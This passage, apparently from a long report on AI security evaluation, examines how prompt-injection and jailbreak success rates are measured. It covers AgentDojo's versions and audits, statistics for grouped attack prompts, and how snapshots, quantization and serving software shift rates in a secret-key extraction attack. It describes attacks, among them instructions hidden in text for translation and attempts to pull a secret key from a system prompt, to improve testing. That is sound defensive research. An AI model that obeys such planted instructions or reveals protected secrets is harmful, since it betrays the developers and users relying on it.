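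CAISI used its five goals to demonstrate the effect of repetition and did not describe them as a random sample, so neither 57% nor 80% estimates how often attackers would succeed in general. AgentDojo's full set of 629 scenarios reuses the same 27 goals, so it is less varied than its size might suggest. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's user tasks take only about three steps on average, so adding more tasks of the same kind would provide little evidence about agents doing long jobs.

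### Which version of AgentDojo

CAISI, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, spent several days improving AgentDojo and published its modified copy (a fork) as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. According to its catalogue entry, the fork fixes bugs, removes some low-quality tasks and connects AgentDojo to the British testing software Inspect. It also adds goals involving mass data theft and an environment in which the agent can run programs. The original project has since adopted most of the fixes and the data-theft goals, so even the original AgentDojo has different tests depending on the version.

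The original project uses separate version numbers for its tasks and its software. *SecInfer* (2025) reports both, using benchmark v1.2.1 and package v0.1.34. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 scenarios in v1.2.1, compared with the original 629. Inspect Evals also uses the v1.2.1 tasks but lists one fewer Slack user task, which implies 944 scenarios, excluding the added program-running tasks.

| Version | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Banking | Total |
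|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (v1) | 240 | 105 | 140 | 144 | 629 |
| v1.2.1 | 560 | 105 | 140 | 144 | 949 |
| Inspect Evals | 560 | 100 | 140 | 144 | 944 |

The entire increase in scenarios between v1 and v1.2.1 is in Workspace, which went from six attacker goals to 14 and from 38% of the scenarios to 59%. If attackers hijacked a model in 20% of Workspace scenarios and 60% of the others, its overall rate would fall from 45% on v1 to 36% on v1.2.1, so it would look safer even though it hadn't changed.

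Published results for the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o differ by even more. Inspect Evals cites a success rate of 47.69% from AgentDojo's public leaderboard but measured 31.4% in its own implementation, using the same type of attack. The leaderboard rate equals 300 out of 629, which suggests that it was measured on the original scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 11 to 21 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

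A 31.4% success rate on 944 scenarios is about 296 successes, almost the same number as before. This would make sense if the added goals hardly ever succeeded against GPT-4o, but successes against Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 46 to about 80. Inspect Evals does not explain the discrepancy. It also replaced the code that runs the agent, and the totals cannot separate the effect of the new code from that of the new tasks. Running the original tasks with the new code would help separate them.

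Bhagwatkar and colleagues audited AgentDojo in 2025 and found further flaws. Some injections overwrote information that the user's task required, such as the amount due on a bill, so the agent could not finish the task even if it ignored the attack. Some checks were also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent had to send someone a summary, but it failed the check if the recipient's inbox gained more than one message, even when one of them was the correct summary. After the team fixed these problems, GPT-4o completed 72% of user tasks under attack, up from 61%.

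Those corrections concern whether the agent finished the user's work, so they don't show that AgentDojo's attack success rates were wrong. The same team did find a flaw that affected the attack success rate in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The test added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the team let the agent choose its own tools, the success rate fell from 74% to 9%.

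Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that testers switch to their corrected version, AgentDojo-Revised. That would improve the test but give readers another version to keep track of. In October 2026, *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) still used v1, while *SecPO* used v1.2.1. Neither choice is wrong, but the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

Even the version number does not fully identify a test. *Render Before Reading* uses 130 of the scenarios. *Heads of Security* (2026) leaves out two Workspace user tasks for one model and five for another because they can exceed the models' limits on text length. *SecPO* and *SecOPD* both use a defence that repeats the user's request, and in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test that defence alone cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 58% to 28%. A usable label would therefore give the benchmark and package versions, the scenarios, the attack,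 the attempt budget and any defence.

If readers had results for each scenario, they could compare two models on only the scenarios that were identical in both tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page gives item-by-item results for 29 systems, but it does not define what counts as a correct response to an attack.

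## A re-analysis that groups similar attack prompts

CAISI's 25 attempts per attack could not make up for having only five attacker goals. Rewording the same attack many times has a similar limit, which is easier to miss because each rewording counts as a new prompt. Suppose a tester has ten ideas for hijacking Ana's email assistant, such as a fake notice from the IT department, and words each one in 25 ways, for a total of 250 prompts. If the assistant ignores the first fake notice, it will probably ignore most of the other 24, so the tester learns less from them than they would from 24 new ideas.

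*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that automatically finds groups of similar attack prompts and adjusts the success rate for them. The team, at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, released a first version in October 2025. The model predicts the results of reworded attacks far better than a single success rate does, but its intervals are too narrow to indicate how well other attacks would work.

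### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the information lost to grouping with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of prompts per group and *r* is the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same group. Both letters had other meanings in the formula for CAISI's goals. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would provide as much information.

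The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each result has variance *v*, any two results in a group have covariance *rv*. The variance of the average of *m* results in a group is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, divided by *m*², which equals (*v*/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). Independent results would have a variance of *v*/*m*, so grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

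With ten groups of 25 prompts and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, so the 250 prompts carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. If 30% of the attacks succeed, an interval that ignores the grouping runs from about 24% to 36%. Accounting for the grouping widens it to about 14% to 46%. A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. It means that, when the average success rate is 30%, the groups' success rates have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

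Writing more versions of the same ten ideas barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 versions of each, the tester would have 1,000 prompts but an effective sample size of about 33, and no number of versions could raise it above 10/0.3, or 33.3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same kind of ceiling for a model's repeated ratings of a single item. With the same total of 250 prompts, fifty ideas with five versions each would give an effective sample size of about 114.

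The same calculation applies to AgentDojo's original 629 scenarios, which average about 23 per attacker goal. If *r* were 0.3 there, they would give about as much statistical precision as 82 independent scenarios.

### How strongly similar prompts are correlated

The correlation has to be estimated from data, and it varies widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.74 between maths problems built from the same template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 10 templates instead of from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points. 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks taken from the same software project, the typical correlation was about 0.03.

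*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests models' advice on industrial maintenance, drew about 45 questions from each underlying rule, and results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.90. This correlation reduced the effective sample size to about 130. Accounting for it made the confidence intervals about six times as wide, so three leading models that scored within a point of each other were no longer distinguishable.

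These tests measure ability rather than resistance to attack. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that testers also build attack prompts from templates and paraphrases. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures about leading models and found none that reported how strongly the results depended on one another. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, traced correlations between prompts partly to similar meaning and partly to shared weaknesses in the models. Grouping prompts by wording would capture similar meaning but could miss a weakness that two differently worded attacks exploit.

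### How the Turing model works

Llewellyn's team ran each prompt 25 times on each model. It then used a separate language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program started with each prompt in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups until a chosen number, *S*, remained.

The right number of clusters is unknown, so the statistical model tries many. It draws *S* from a prior, a probability distribution set before anyone looks at the results:

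*B* ~ Binomial(50*n*, 0.01)

*S* = min(*n*, *B* + 1)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from", and *n* is the number of prompts. *B* is the number of successes in 50*n* tries, each with a 1% chance of success, so *S* averages about *n*/2 + 1.

Every prompt in cluster *k* then gets the same chance of success, *p*ₖ. If *x*ᵢ is the number of successes in 25 runs of prompt *i*, the model is:

*x*ᵢ ~ Binomial(25, *p*ₖ)

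*p*ₖ ~ Beta(1, 1)

The binomial line treats the 25 runs as tosses of one biased coin with success rate *p*, so the probability of exactly *x* successes is C(25, *x*) × *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)²⁵⁻ˣ. The beta line is the prior for *p*. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is a curve over rates from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹. When *a* and *b* are both 1, the curve is flat, so every rate starts out equally plausible.

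Combining the two distributions gives Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*) for a cluster's rate after *s* successes and *f* failures. If a cluster of four versions of an attack has 30 successes in 100 total runs, the result is Beta(31, 71), which has a mean of about 30% and puts 95% of its probability between about 22% and 40%. That range is a credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% chance of containing the rate if the model and its prior are right.

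The overall success rate is the plain average over clusters:

*p̄* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₛ)/*S*

A computer repeats the whole process 10,000 times with different values of *S* and gives more weight to groupings that make the results more probable. If two prompts each succeed in 10 of 25 runs, those results are three times as probable under one shared success rate as under two separate ones, so grouping them together gets more weight. If one prompt succeeds in all 25 runs and the other in none, the results are about ten trillion times as probable under separate rates.

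### Testing the model's predictions

The prompts came from Garak, an open-source scanner that sends stock attacks to language models. Llewellyn and colleagues used four sets of 36 to 64 prompts each. In one set, the model is asked for control codes that can disrupt other software. In another, it is asked to repeat a word forever, which may make it produce unrelated text. In the third, it is asked for JavaScript code, and the attack succeeds if the code names a package that doesn't exist. The fourth set hides an instruction in text that the model is supposed to translate into French. Only the fourth resembles prompt injection by Willison's test. The sets are repetitive, and most of the JavaScript prompts come from writing each task in four standard phrasings.

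The 2025 version compared nine open models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters. Some were Transformers, the standard design, which relates each new word to all the earlier ones. Others used Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, and one combined the two designs. The team grouped the models by training data to make the comparison fairer. Five were trained on the same public text collection, two were Falcon models, and the last two were Llama 3.2 and a Mamba-style model trained to imitate a Llama model.

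The team judged its method by how well it predicted results for prompts it had not seen. The score is the logarithm of the probability the method gave the actual results, so scores closer to zero are better. In one comparison in the 2025 version, the score was −567.3 when all prompts shared one success rate and −96.8 with clustering. The 2026 version gives scores for a Mamba model and a Transformer, Pythia, each with 2.8 billion parameters. As a simple benchmark, the last column below shows the score for treating every count from 0 to 25 successes as equally likely.

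| Attack set | Prompts | Mamba, one rate | Mamba, clustered | Transformer, one rate | Transformer, clustered | Equal odds for every count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes | 58 | −566 | −133 | −428 | −203 | −189 |
| Repeated word | 36 | −155 | −97 | −128 | −87 | −117 |
| Hidden instruction | 64 | −239 | −212 | −237 | −175 | −209 |
| JavaScript | 64 | −98 | −55 | −76 | −55 | −209 |

The clustered model scores better than the single-rate model in every comparison, but the single-rate model is a weak baseline. If the shared rate is 31% and a prompt succeeds in all 25 runs, the single-rate model gives that result a probability of about one in five trillion, and a few such prompts ruin its score. Guessing equal odds uses no information about the attacks, yet it beats the single-rate model on every set except JavaScript. For Mamba on control codes, this guess closes nearly nine-tenths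 of the gap between the single-rate and clustered models. In two of the eight comparisons, it also beats the clustered model.

Most of the largest improvement therefore comes from letting prompts differ at all, rather than from identifying similar ones. A fairer comparison would be with a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own rate drawn from a beta distribution fitted to the data. The equal-odds guess is a special case of this model. The team tried a version in which every prompt had its own rate, but it scored −558 for Mamba on control codes, so it evidently still predicted new prompts from something close to the average.

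The team also held out prompts in a way that favoured clustering. They spread each group of similar prompts across all five parts of the data, so a prompt in the test part usually had reworded versions in the training part. The scores therefore measure how well the model predicts results for a new wording of a known attack. Qiu found a similar overlap in an early version of the maths analysis, where versions of the same question appeared on both sides of the split. Qiu then redid the split by original question. Holding out whole groups of attacks would show whether the Turing model can predict results for a new attack idea.

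### Transformer and Mamba rates after clustering

The choice of groups changes which model looks safer. The team calculated rates using both its automatic clusters and groups that people had labelled by hand.

| Attack set | All prompts equal: Mamba / Transformer | Automatic clusters: Mamba / Transformer | Hand-labelled clusters: Mamba / Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes | 31% / 21% | 26% / 24% | 20% / 23% |
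| Repeated word | 59% / 70% | 58% / 67% | 59% / 70% |
| Hidden instruction | 41% / 40% | 43% / 42% | 46% / 41% |
| JavaScript | 4% / 4% | 5% / 5% | 5% / 5% |

With automatic clusters, the only large remaining difference is on the repeated-word attack, where the credible interval is 56% to 60% for Mamba and 64% to 69% for the Transformer. The Transformer was more vulnerable to this attack in all three calculations. Mamba's apparent weakness to control-code prompts shrinks from ten points to two with automatic clusters, and reverses with hand-labelled ones. On the hidden instruction, the only real prompt injection of the four attacks, there is almost no difference with automatic clusters, but Mamba is five points higher with hand-labelled ones.

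In the nine-model comparison, Llewellyn and colleagues found that converting a Llama Transformer to the Mamba design changed its vulnerabilities. They advised choosing an architecture based on which attacks matter for the application, rather than treating one as safer in general. With so few models of each kind, even a clear difference might be due to one training run rather than the architecture.

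The control-code rates change because averaging over clusters estimates a different quantity. When every prompt counts equally, an idea that the tester worded in 20 ways has ten times the influence of an idea worded in two, whereas averaging over clusters gives both ideas the same influence. Neither weighting reflects how often attackers would use each idea, so a report should state which one it used and preferably give both rates.

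Equal weighting also makes the result sensitive to how finely the program divides the prompts. In the 2025 version, nearly identical instructions to print "Haha pwned!" ended up in at least four clusters, each weighted as much as any other cluster. The prior may contribute to this splitting. For 64 prompts, it favours about 33 clusters and gives a probability of less than one in a thousand to 16 or fewer. There would be 16 clusters if every attack came in four phrasings. The team tried other priors and reported that only strongly informative ones changed the results much.

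The re-analysis also overestimates low success rates, because its flat prior pulls every rate towards 50%. A prompt in a cluster of its own that never succeeds in 25 runs still enters the average at 1/27, or 3.7%. In the JavaScript results, the observed rate was 4% for both models, but giving every prompt its own rate raised the estimate to 7%. Clustering lowered the estimate to 5% by pooling more runs. For a deployed assistant that resists nearly every attack, even a distortion of one percentage point could be larger than the true rate.

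The rates are probably weak evidence about such assistants. Pythia and this Mamba model are base models, which learned to continue text but had no further training to follow instructions or resist attacks. The scoring is also crude for the translation task. Garak looks for target words in the output, so a model that copied the hidden sentence while translating could count as hijacked. The statistical method would work on any model, but the correlation between similar prompts may differ in an assistant whose developer has trained it against common attacks.

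### Standard errors clustered by scenario

A simpler remedy keeps the ordinary success rate and corrects only its standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for questions that come in related groups. If *s* is one result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), *s̄* is the overall rate and *n* is the number of results, the clustered standard error is:

(1/*n*) × √(sum over groups of (sum within the group of (*s* − *s̄*))²)

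When results within a group rise and fall together, their deviations from the average add up before the squaring, instead of mostly canceling as they would if the results were unrelated, so the standard error grows. In tests of Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on one set of reading questions but only 10% larger on another.

Suppose the ten attack ideas on Ana's assistant produce 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 15 and 22 successes out of 25 each. The overall rate is 75 out of 250, or 30%. The ordinary standard error is 2.9 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 8.2 points, which gives an interval of about 14% to 46%. The Turing model with the same ten clusters would give about 27% to 36%, which is narrower than the 24% to 36% obtained by ignoring the groups.

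The published results have the same pattern. In all eight combinations of attack set and model, the automatic clusters produced a narrower interval than treating the prompts as independent did. This happens because *p̄* is the average over only the clusters in this test. More runs make each cluster's estimated rate more precise, so with enough runs the interval would shrink to almost nothing, even if the tester had only three attack ideas. Such an interval is reasonable if those attacks are the only ones of interest, but misleading if they represent the many others an attacker might try. The design effect and clustered standard errors are meant to capture the uncertainty from testing only a sample of possible attacks.

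Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that they give overly narrow intervals in small tests. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole templates. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. Widening the ordinary interval with a correlation estimated from earlier data worked better and raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the maths problems. For a new attack test, a tester could take the correlation from an older test with more groups, if one exists.

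It may be tempting to round the effective sample size to 30 and put it into the exact binomial method. Kaur warns against this, because that method requires a whole number of truly independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. Bowyer and colleagues describe a version for grouped questions that would also repair the main gap in the Turing model:

*p*ₖ ~ Beta(*dθ*, *d*(1 − *θ*))

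This is a Bayesian hierarchical model in the usual sense, because it estimates both an overall rate, *θ*, and the groups' rates, which vary around it. *d* controls how much they vary. The correlation within a group, *r*, is 1/(*d* + 1), so *r* = 0.3 corresponds to a *d* of about 2.3. Estimates for groups with little data move towards *θ* instead of 50%. The interval for *θ* stays wide when there are few groups, however often the tester repeats each prompt. A tester could keep the Turing team's automatic clusters and use this model to estimate their rates.

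The tester often doesn't need automatic clusters, because whoever wrote the prompts knows which ones share a template. Choosing the groups still requires thought, because Qiu shows that the design effect can fit well even when the groups are topics whose mix the tester could have held constant. A sensible rule is to group by whatever would be different if someone wrote the test again. For Ana's assistant that is the attack idea, while for AgentDojo it is at least the attacker's goal. AgentDojo's scenarios also share user tasks, so its results depend on one another through both attacker goals and user tasks, which calls for a two-way bootstrap.

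To compare two models on the same prompts, Miller recommends clustering the paired differences between their results, because pairing cancels out much of the variation in prompt difficulty. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered and paired intervals from item-by-item results. Applying this method to the Turing data would better test whether the Transformer's extra vulnerability to repeated-word prompts extends beyond the few words Garak uses, including "poem", "book" and "company".

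## One model name, several versions

A tester comparing two models on the same prompts also has to know exactly which models produced the results. A name such as GPT-3.5 Turbo can refer to several snapshots, and if a study gives only the name, readers can't tell which one it tested.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 security papers that relied on language models. Of these, 53 (73.6%) did not identify their models precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work, and another nine (12.5%) did so for only some of their models. None of these 62 papers discussed the omission. The team also attacked several versions of the same models and found that the success rate could more than triple from one version to the next.

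### The review of 72 papers

The team searched eight leading conferences, four in security and four in software engineering, for papers from 2023 and 2024. Keyword searches returned over 1,000 candidates, and the team kept the 72 whose main contribution required a language model. Of these, 38 studied the security or safety of the models themselves, and the other 34 used models for tasks such as finding flaws in software.

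Two of the fifteen reviewers independently checked each paper for nine common problems, then discussed any disagreements. A group of ten reviewers settled the 25 labels (of 648) on which a pair could not agree.

A paper failed the standard for identifying a model if it omitted the snapshot, the revision of a downloaded model or its quantization level. The 53 papers that failed may range from those that wrote only "GPT-4" to those that left out a single detail, and the published totals do not separate them. The team could not report how OpenAI's models were quantized in its own tests, because OpenAI does not disclose this. The team's list of the open models it tested has two entries for Llama 2 and none for CodeLlama, so one entry is probably mislabelled.

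No paper discussed the problem, but this means less than it seems to, because researchers who noticed it could usually remove it from their papers by adding a version number.

### Success rates by snapshot

In the team's attack test, the developer puts a secret key in the model's instructions and tells the model never to reveal it. The attacker, writing as the user, tries to get the key, and an attempt succeeds if the reply contains it. This is direct prompt injection by Willison's criterion.

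The researchers planned 1,000 attempts per snapshot, spread evenly over 16 types of attack. They drew the developer's instructions at random from 1,000 variations. They tested OpenAI's models in July 2025. The table adds Wilson intervals to their results.

| Product | Snapshot | Success rate per attempt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 4.63% | 3.5% to 6.1% |
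| GPT-3.5 Turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 16.11% | 14.0% to 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0314 | 9.56% | 7.9% to 11.5% |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0613 | 8.05% | 6.5% to 9.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-1106-preview | 1.81% | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-0125-preview | 2.13% | 1.4% to 3.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 2.31% | 1.5% to 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 1.01% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 0.10% | 0.0% to 0.6% |
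| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 0.20% | 0.1% to 0.7% |

With 1,000 trials, the sampling error is about 3 points either way for a rate near 50%, and smaller for the low rates in this table. The newer of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots was more vulnerable by 11.5 points, with an interval of about 9 to 14, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Since each type of attack made up only about 6% of the attempts, at least two types must have worked better on the newer snapshot.

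Most of the differences between snapshots of the other products could be due to chance, although Evertz and colleagues describe the differences as smaller but still notable. The gap between the two GPT-4 snapshots is 1.5 points, with an interval from about −1 to 4, and the three GPT-4 Turbo rates are within half a point of one another.

For GPT-4o, the evidence that OpenAI made the model more resistant after May is only suggestive. The rates imply about ten successes for the May snapshot, one for August and two for November, which is too few for the normal approximation. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for May against August and 0.04 for May against November. But the table contains eight pairs of snapshots that share a product name, and a simple correction for eight comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006, which neither comparison meets.

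Because about 62 attempts used each type of attack, these calculations apply to the 16 types tested and say less about other attacks.

The judge's version matters too. In a separate experiment, the team asked three OpenAI models to find hateful posts in a set that earlier researchers had labelled. gpt-4-0613 found 82% of the hateful posts, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 found 62% and gpt-4-0125-preview found 41%. The team presents these as snapshots of GPT-4, although it lists the last one under GPT-4 Turbo in its attack test. A tester who switched between such versions of a "GPT-4" judge could measure a different attack success rate even if the model under attack had not changed.

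### Quantized copies of the same model

Quantization reduces the precision of a model's weights to save memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Because anyone can quantize an open model, many quantized versions circulate under one name.

The team ran the secret-key test on copies of three open models. Some came from Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and the rest from TheBloke, an account that published quantized copies.

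| Model and source | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 5-bit | 6-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 41.0% | 15.5% | 18.6% | 15.7% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 62.2% | 61.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 8.1% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 17.4% | 29.6% | 25.5% | 7.2% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
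| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 22.6% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Many of these gaps are larger than the sampling error, but they don't all go in the same direction. Among Ollama's copies, the 2-bit versions of CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 revealed the key more often than the unquantized versions, by 51 and 11 points. The 2-bit version of Llama 2 revealed it less often. It may have been too damaged to repeat the key, which would be scored as resistance. The 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 revealed the key less than half as often as the unquantized one, a gap of 11 points (interval about 8 to 14). A reader who doesn't know the quantization level therefore can't correct for it with a simple rule.

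The source of the copy also mattered. Ollama's 8-bit copy of CodeLlama revealed the key in 14% of attempts and TheBloke's in 63%, although the unquantized copies had nearly equal rates. Lower precision alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because both copies had 8 bits per weight. One possible explanation is that the two copies received the prompt in different formats.

The TheBloke results are probably less precise than the paper implies. The first three CodeLlama rates, 67.35%, 70.41% and 58.16%, equal 66, 69 and 57 out of 98. Of the 14 TheBloke rates, 11 match whole-number counts out of 98, while most of the paper's other rates match counts out of 994. The team probably ran about 100 attempts on each of those 11 copies instead of 1,000, which would raise the sampling error to as much as 10 points. Chance could then explain the differences among TheBloke's quantized copies of CodeLlama,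 though not the 49-point gap at 8 bits.

### Other changes under the same name

A provider can change a model's weights without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model release notes* announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, to improve the style and quality of its replies. Some names are aliases, which point to whichever snapshot the provider chooses. For example, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, gpt-4-turbo-preview pointed to gpt-4-0125-preview.

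The provider can also change the system around the model without changing the model's weights. It may add a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) or filter the model's inputs and outputs. Either could block an attack that would otherwise work. These additions may differ between a provider's website and its API, so a tester needs to state which one they used.

The default amount of reasoning can change too. OpenAI's notes record an update to GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings, and Cisco's comparison of fifteen models examines the effect of switching reasoning on. A chat product may also use more than one model in a conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which the product could switch models for individual messages on sensitive topics. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison,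 2025).

People who download an open model control the weights but still depend on the software that serves it. That software wraps each prompt in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Most models come with their own template, but some rely on the one in the serving software. For those models, a software update could change the input even if the weights and the prompt stay the same.

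### A 42-point discrepancy with no known cause

In *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) investigated whether serving software had caused a large discrepancy between two rounds of their own jailbreak tests. In each round, they measured how much more often each of eleven open models gave harmful replies to attack prompts than to plain versions of the same requests. For Gemma 4 31B, this difference changed by about 42 percentage points between rounds and reversed direction. Each round included 3,840 replies from that model, so random variation is very unlikely to explain the change.

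Gu and colleagues concluded that the change in serving software was not a plausible cause of the discrepancy, which remains unexplained. They had run Gemma on version 0.24.0 of Ollama in the first round and version 0.30.8 in the second, and it was the only one of the eleven models that took its template from Ollama. But the template text was identical in both versions, and prompts of five different shapes came out at the same length once Ollama had added the template.

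Incomplete records make the cause harder to find. Only 23% of the entries in the first round's database include an Ollama version, and the team did not record the quantization level for every reply. The judge may have contributed, although the evidence for this is an average across all eleven models and does not settle what happened with Gemma. The average result differed by 6.4 points between rounds when one judge decided what counted as harmful, but by no more than about two points when at least two judges had to agree.

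The team also removed the template to measure how much it matters. About three-quarters of Gemma's replies then broke down, mostly into repeated text, which the judges often scored as harmful. The size of the template's normal effect is therefore still unknown. The team recommends publishing the name and exact version of the serving software, and treating the template as unknown when an outside provider hosts the model.

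### Variation at fixed settings

Recording every version and setting does not guarantee identical replies. According to the international institutes' 2026 guidance, output can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the word with the highest calculated probability.

One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, the total rounds back to 1.00 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then a total of 1.01. When a provider batches requests differently, the same numbers may be added in a different order. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

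In Ana's case, the deciding word might come at the end of the summary, where the assistant either ends its reply or starts the recipe. One run at temperature zero can't show that such a scenario is safe, so the tester should repeat it. Over many scenarios, these near-ties should partly cancel out and affect the overall rate less.

This variation also makes it harder to tell whether a provider has changed a model. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, a tester would need about 110 attempts before the change and another 110 after it for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots. Detecting the 1.5-point gap between the GPT-4 snapshots would take about 5,500 attempts each time.

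### What a date adds

If a report gives an alias and the exact test date, readers may be able to work out which snapshot it used, provided the developer publishes the alias's history. Without a date, they can't tell whether a figure for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" refers to a snapshot that revealed the key in 5% of attempts or one that revealed it in 16%.

The date also helps readers judge whether the attacks were already public, in which case the developer may have trained the model against them. To check this, they also need the model's snapshot and the date the attacks became public.

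If a paper names the dated snapshot it tested, readers can also check whether that model is still available to repeat the test. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. It also says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

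Evertz and colleagues presented their paper in February 2026, and OpenAI retired at least two of the ten snapshots in their table on 26 March. OpenAI scheduled eight of the ten to shut down by 23 October, although its page lists one of them, gpt-4-1106-preview, under both dates. The other two, both versions of GPT-4o, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this only three months ahead, and a poster on its developer forum complained that the company had not given the required notice.

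After that date, most researchers will be unable to reproduce any of the table's ten results by querying the models again, but they could still check the scoring on saved replies. In October 2026, another forum user was looking for archived outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613. Open models avoid this problem as long as someone keeps the files, which is one reason to include at least one open model in any comparison meant to last.

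When a snapshot is shut down, its alias may keep working or be shut down too. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would keep working after OpenAI shut down the August 2025 snapshot, and which model it would then point to. By November, OpenAI had listed both the name and the snapshot for shutdown on 11 December 2026. If OpenAI had moved the name to a new snapshot instead, anyone using it to rerun an old test would have measured a different model, perhaps without realising.

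### Testing a product that changes

A good reason to test the alias anyway is that most people use whatever model the provider currently serves, with its hidden instructions and filters. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that the company regularly adds new models to ChatGPT and retires older ones, and that even subtle changes can affect how people use it. If Ana's assistant runs on an alias, the rate for a fixed snapshot from last spring may be a poor measure of her risk today.

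Testing the alias rather than a snapshot estimates how often attacks succeeded against the product during a particular period, including the effects of any changes the provider made. That estimate helps someone decide whether to keep using the product. It can't show whether one model is more resistant than another, because the filters or hidden instructions may account for the difference.

The testing period should be short. If a tester had made half the attempts on each GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot without knowing that the alias had switched from one to the other, the result would have been about 10%, which is not the true rate for either. A tester who records the time of every attempt can at least look for a sudden change and report the results before and after it separately.

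It is often worth testing both the alias and a dated snapshot. A company could run a small fixed set of attacks on the alias every week to catch large changes, and run the full test on the snapshot when it wants to compare models. If the attack success rate jumped on the alias but stayed the same on the snapshot, the company would know that the served product had changed, but not whether the change was in the weights, a filter or a default setting. If both rates jumped, the company should first check whether it had changed its own attacks, settings or judge.

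## Two attack success rates that did not measure the same thing

Even when two testers attack the same snapshot, their success rates may measure different things. In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They say that for a comparison to be sound, the quantities being estimated (the estimands) must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand.

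If either condition fails, a confidence interval can't fix the comparison. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would narrow both intervals but wouldn't make the comparison fair.

The worked examples are jailbreaks, mostly of models that developers replaced long ago. Their success rates are of little use for judging current models, but they show a scoring flaw that also affects prompt-injection tests.

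### 392 replies against one

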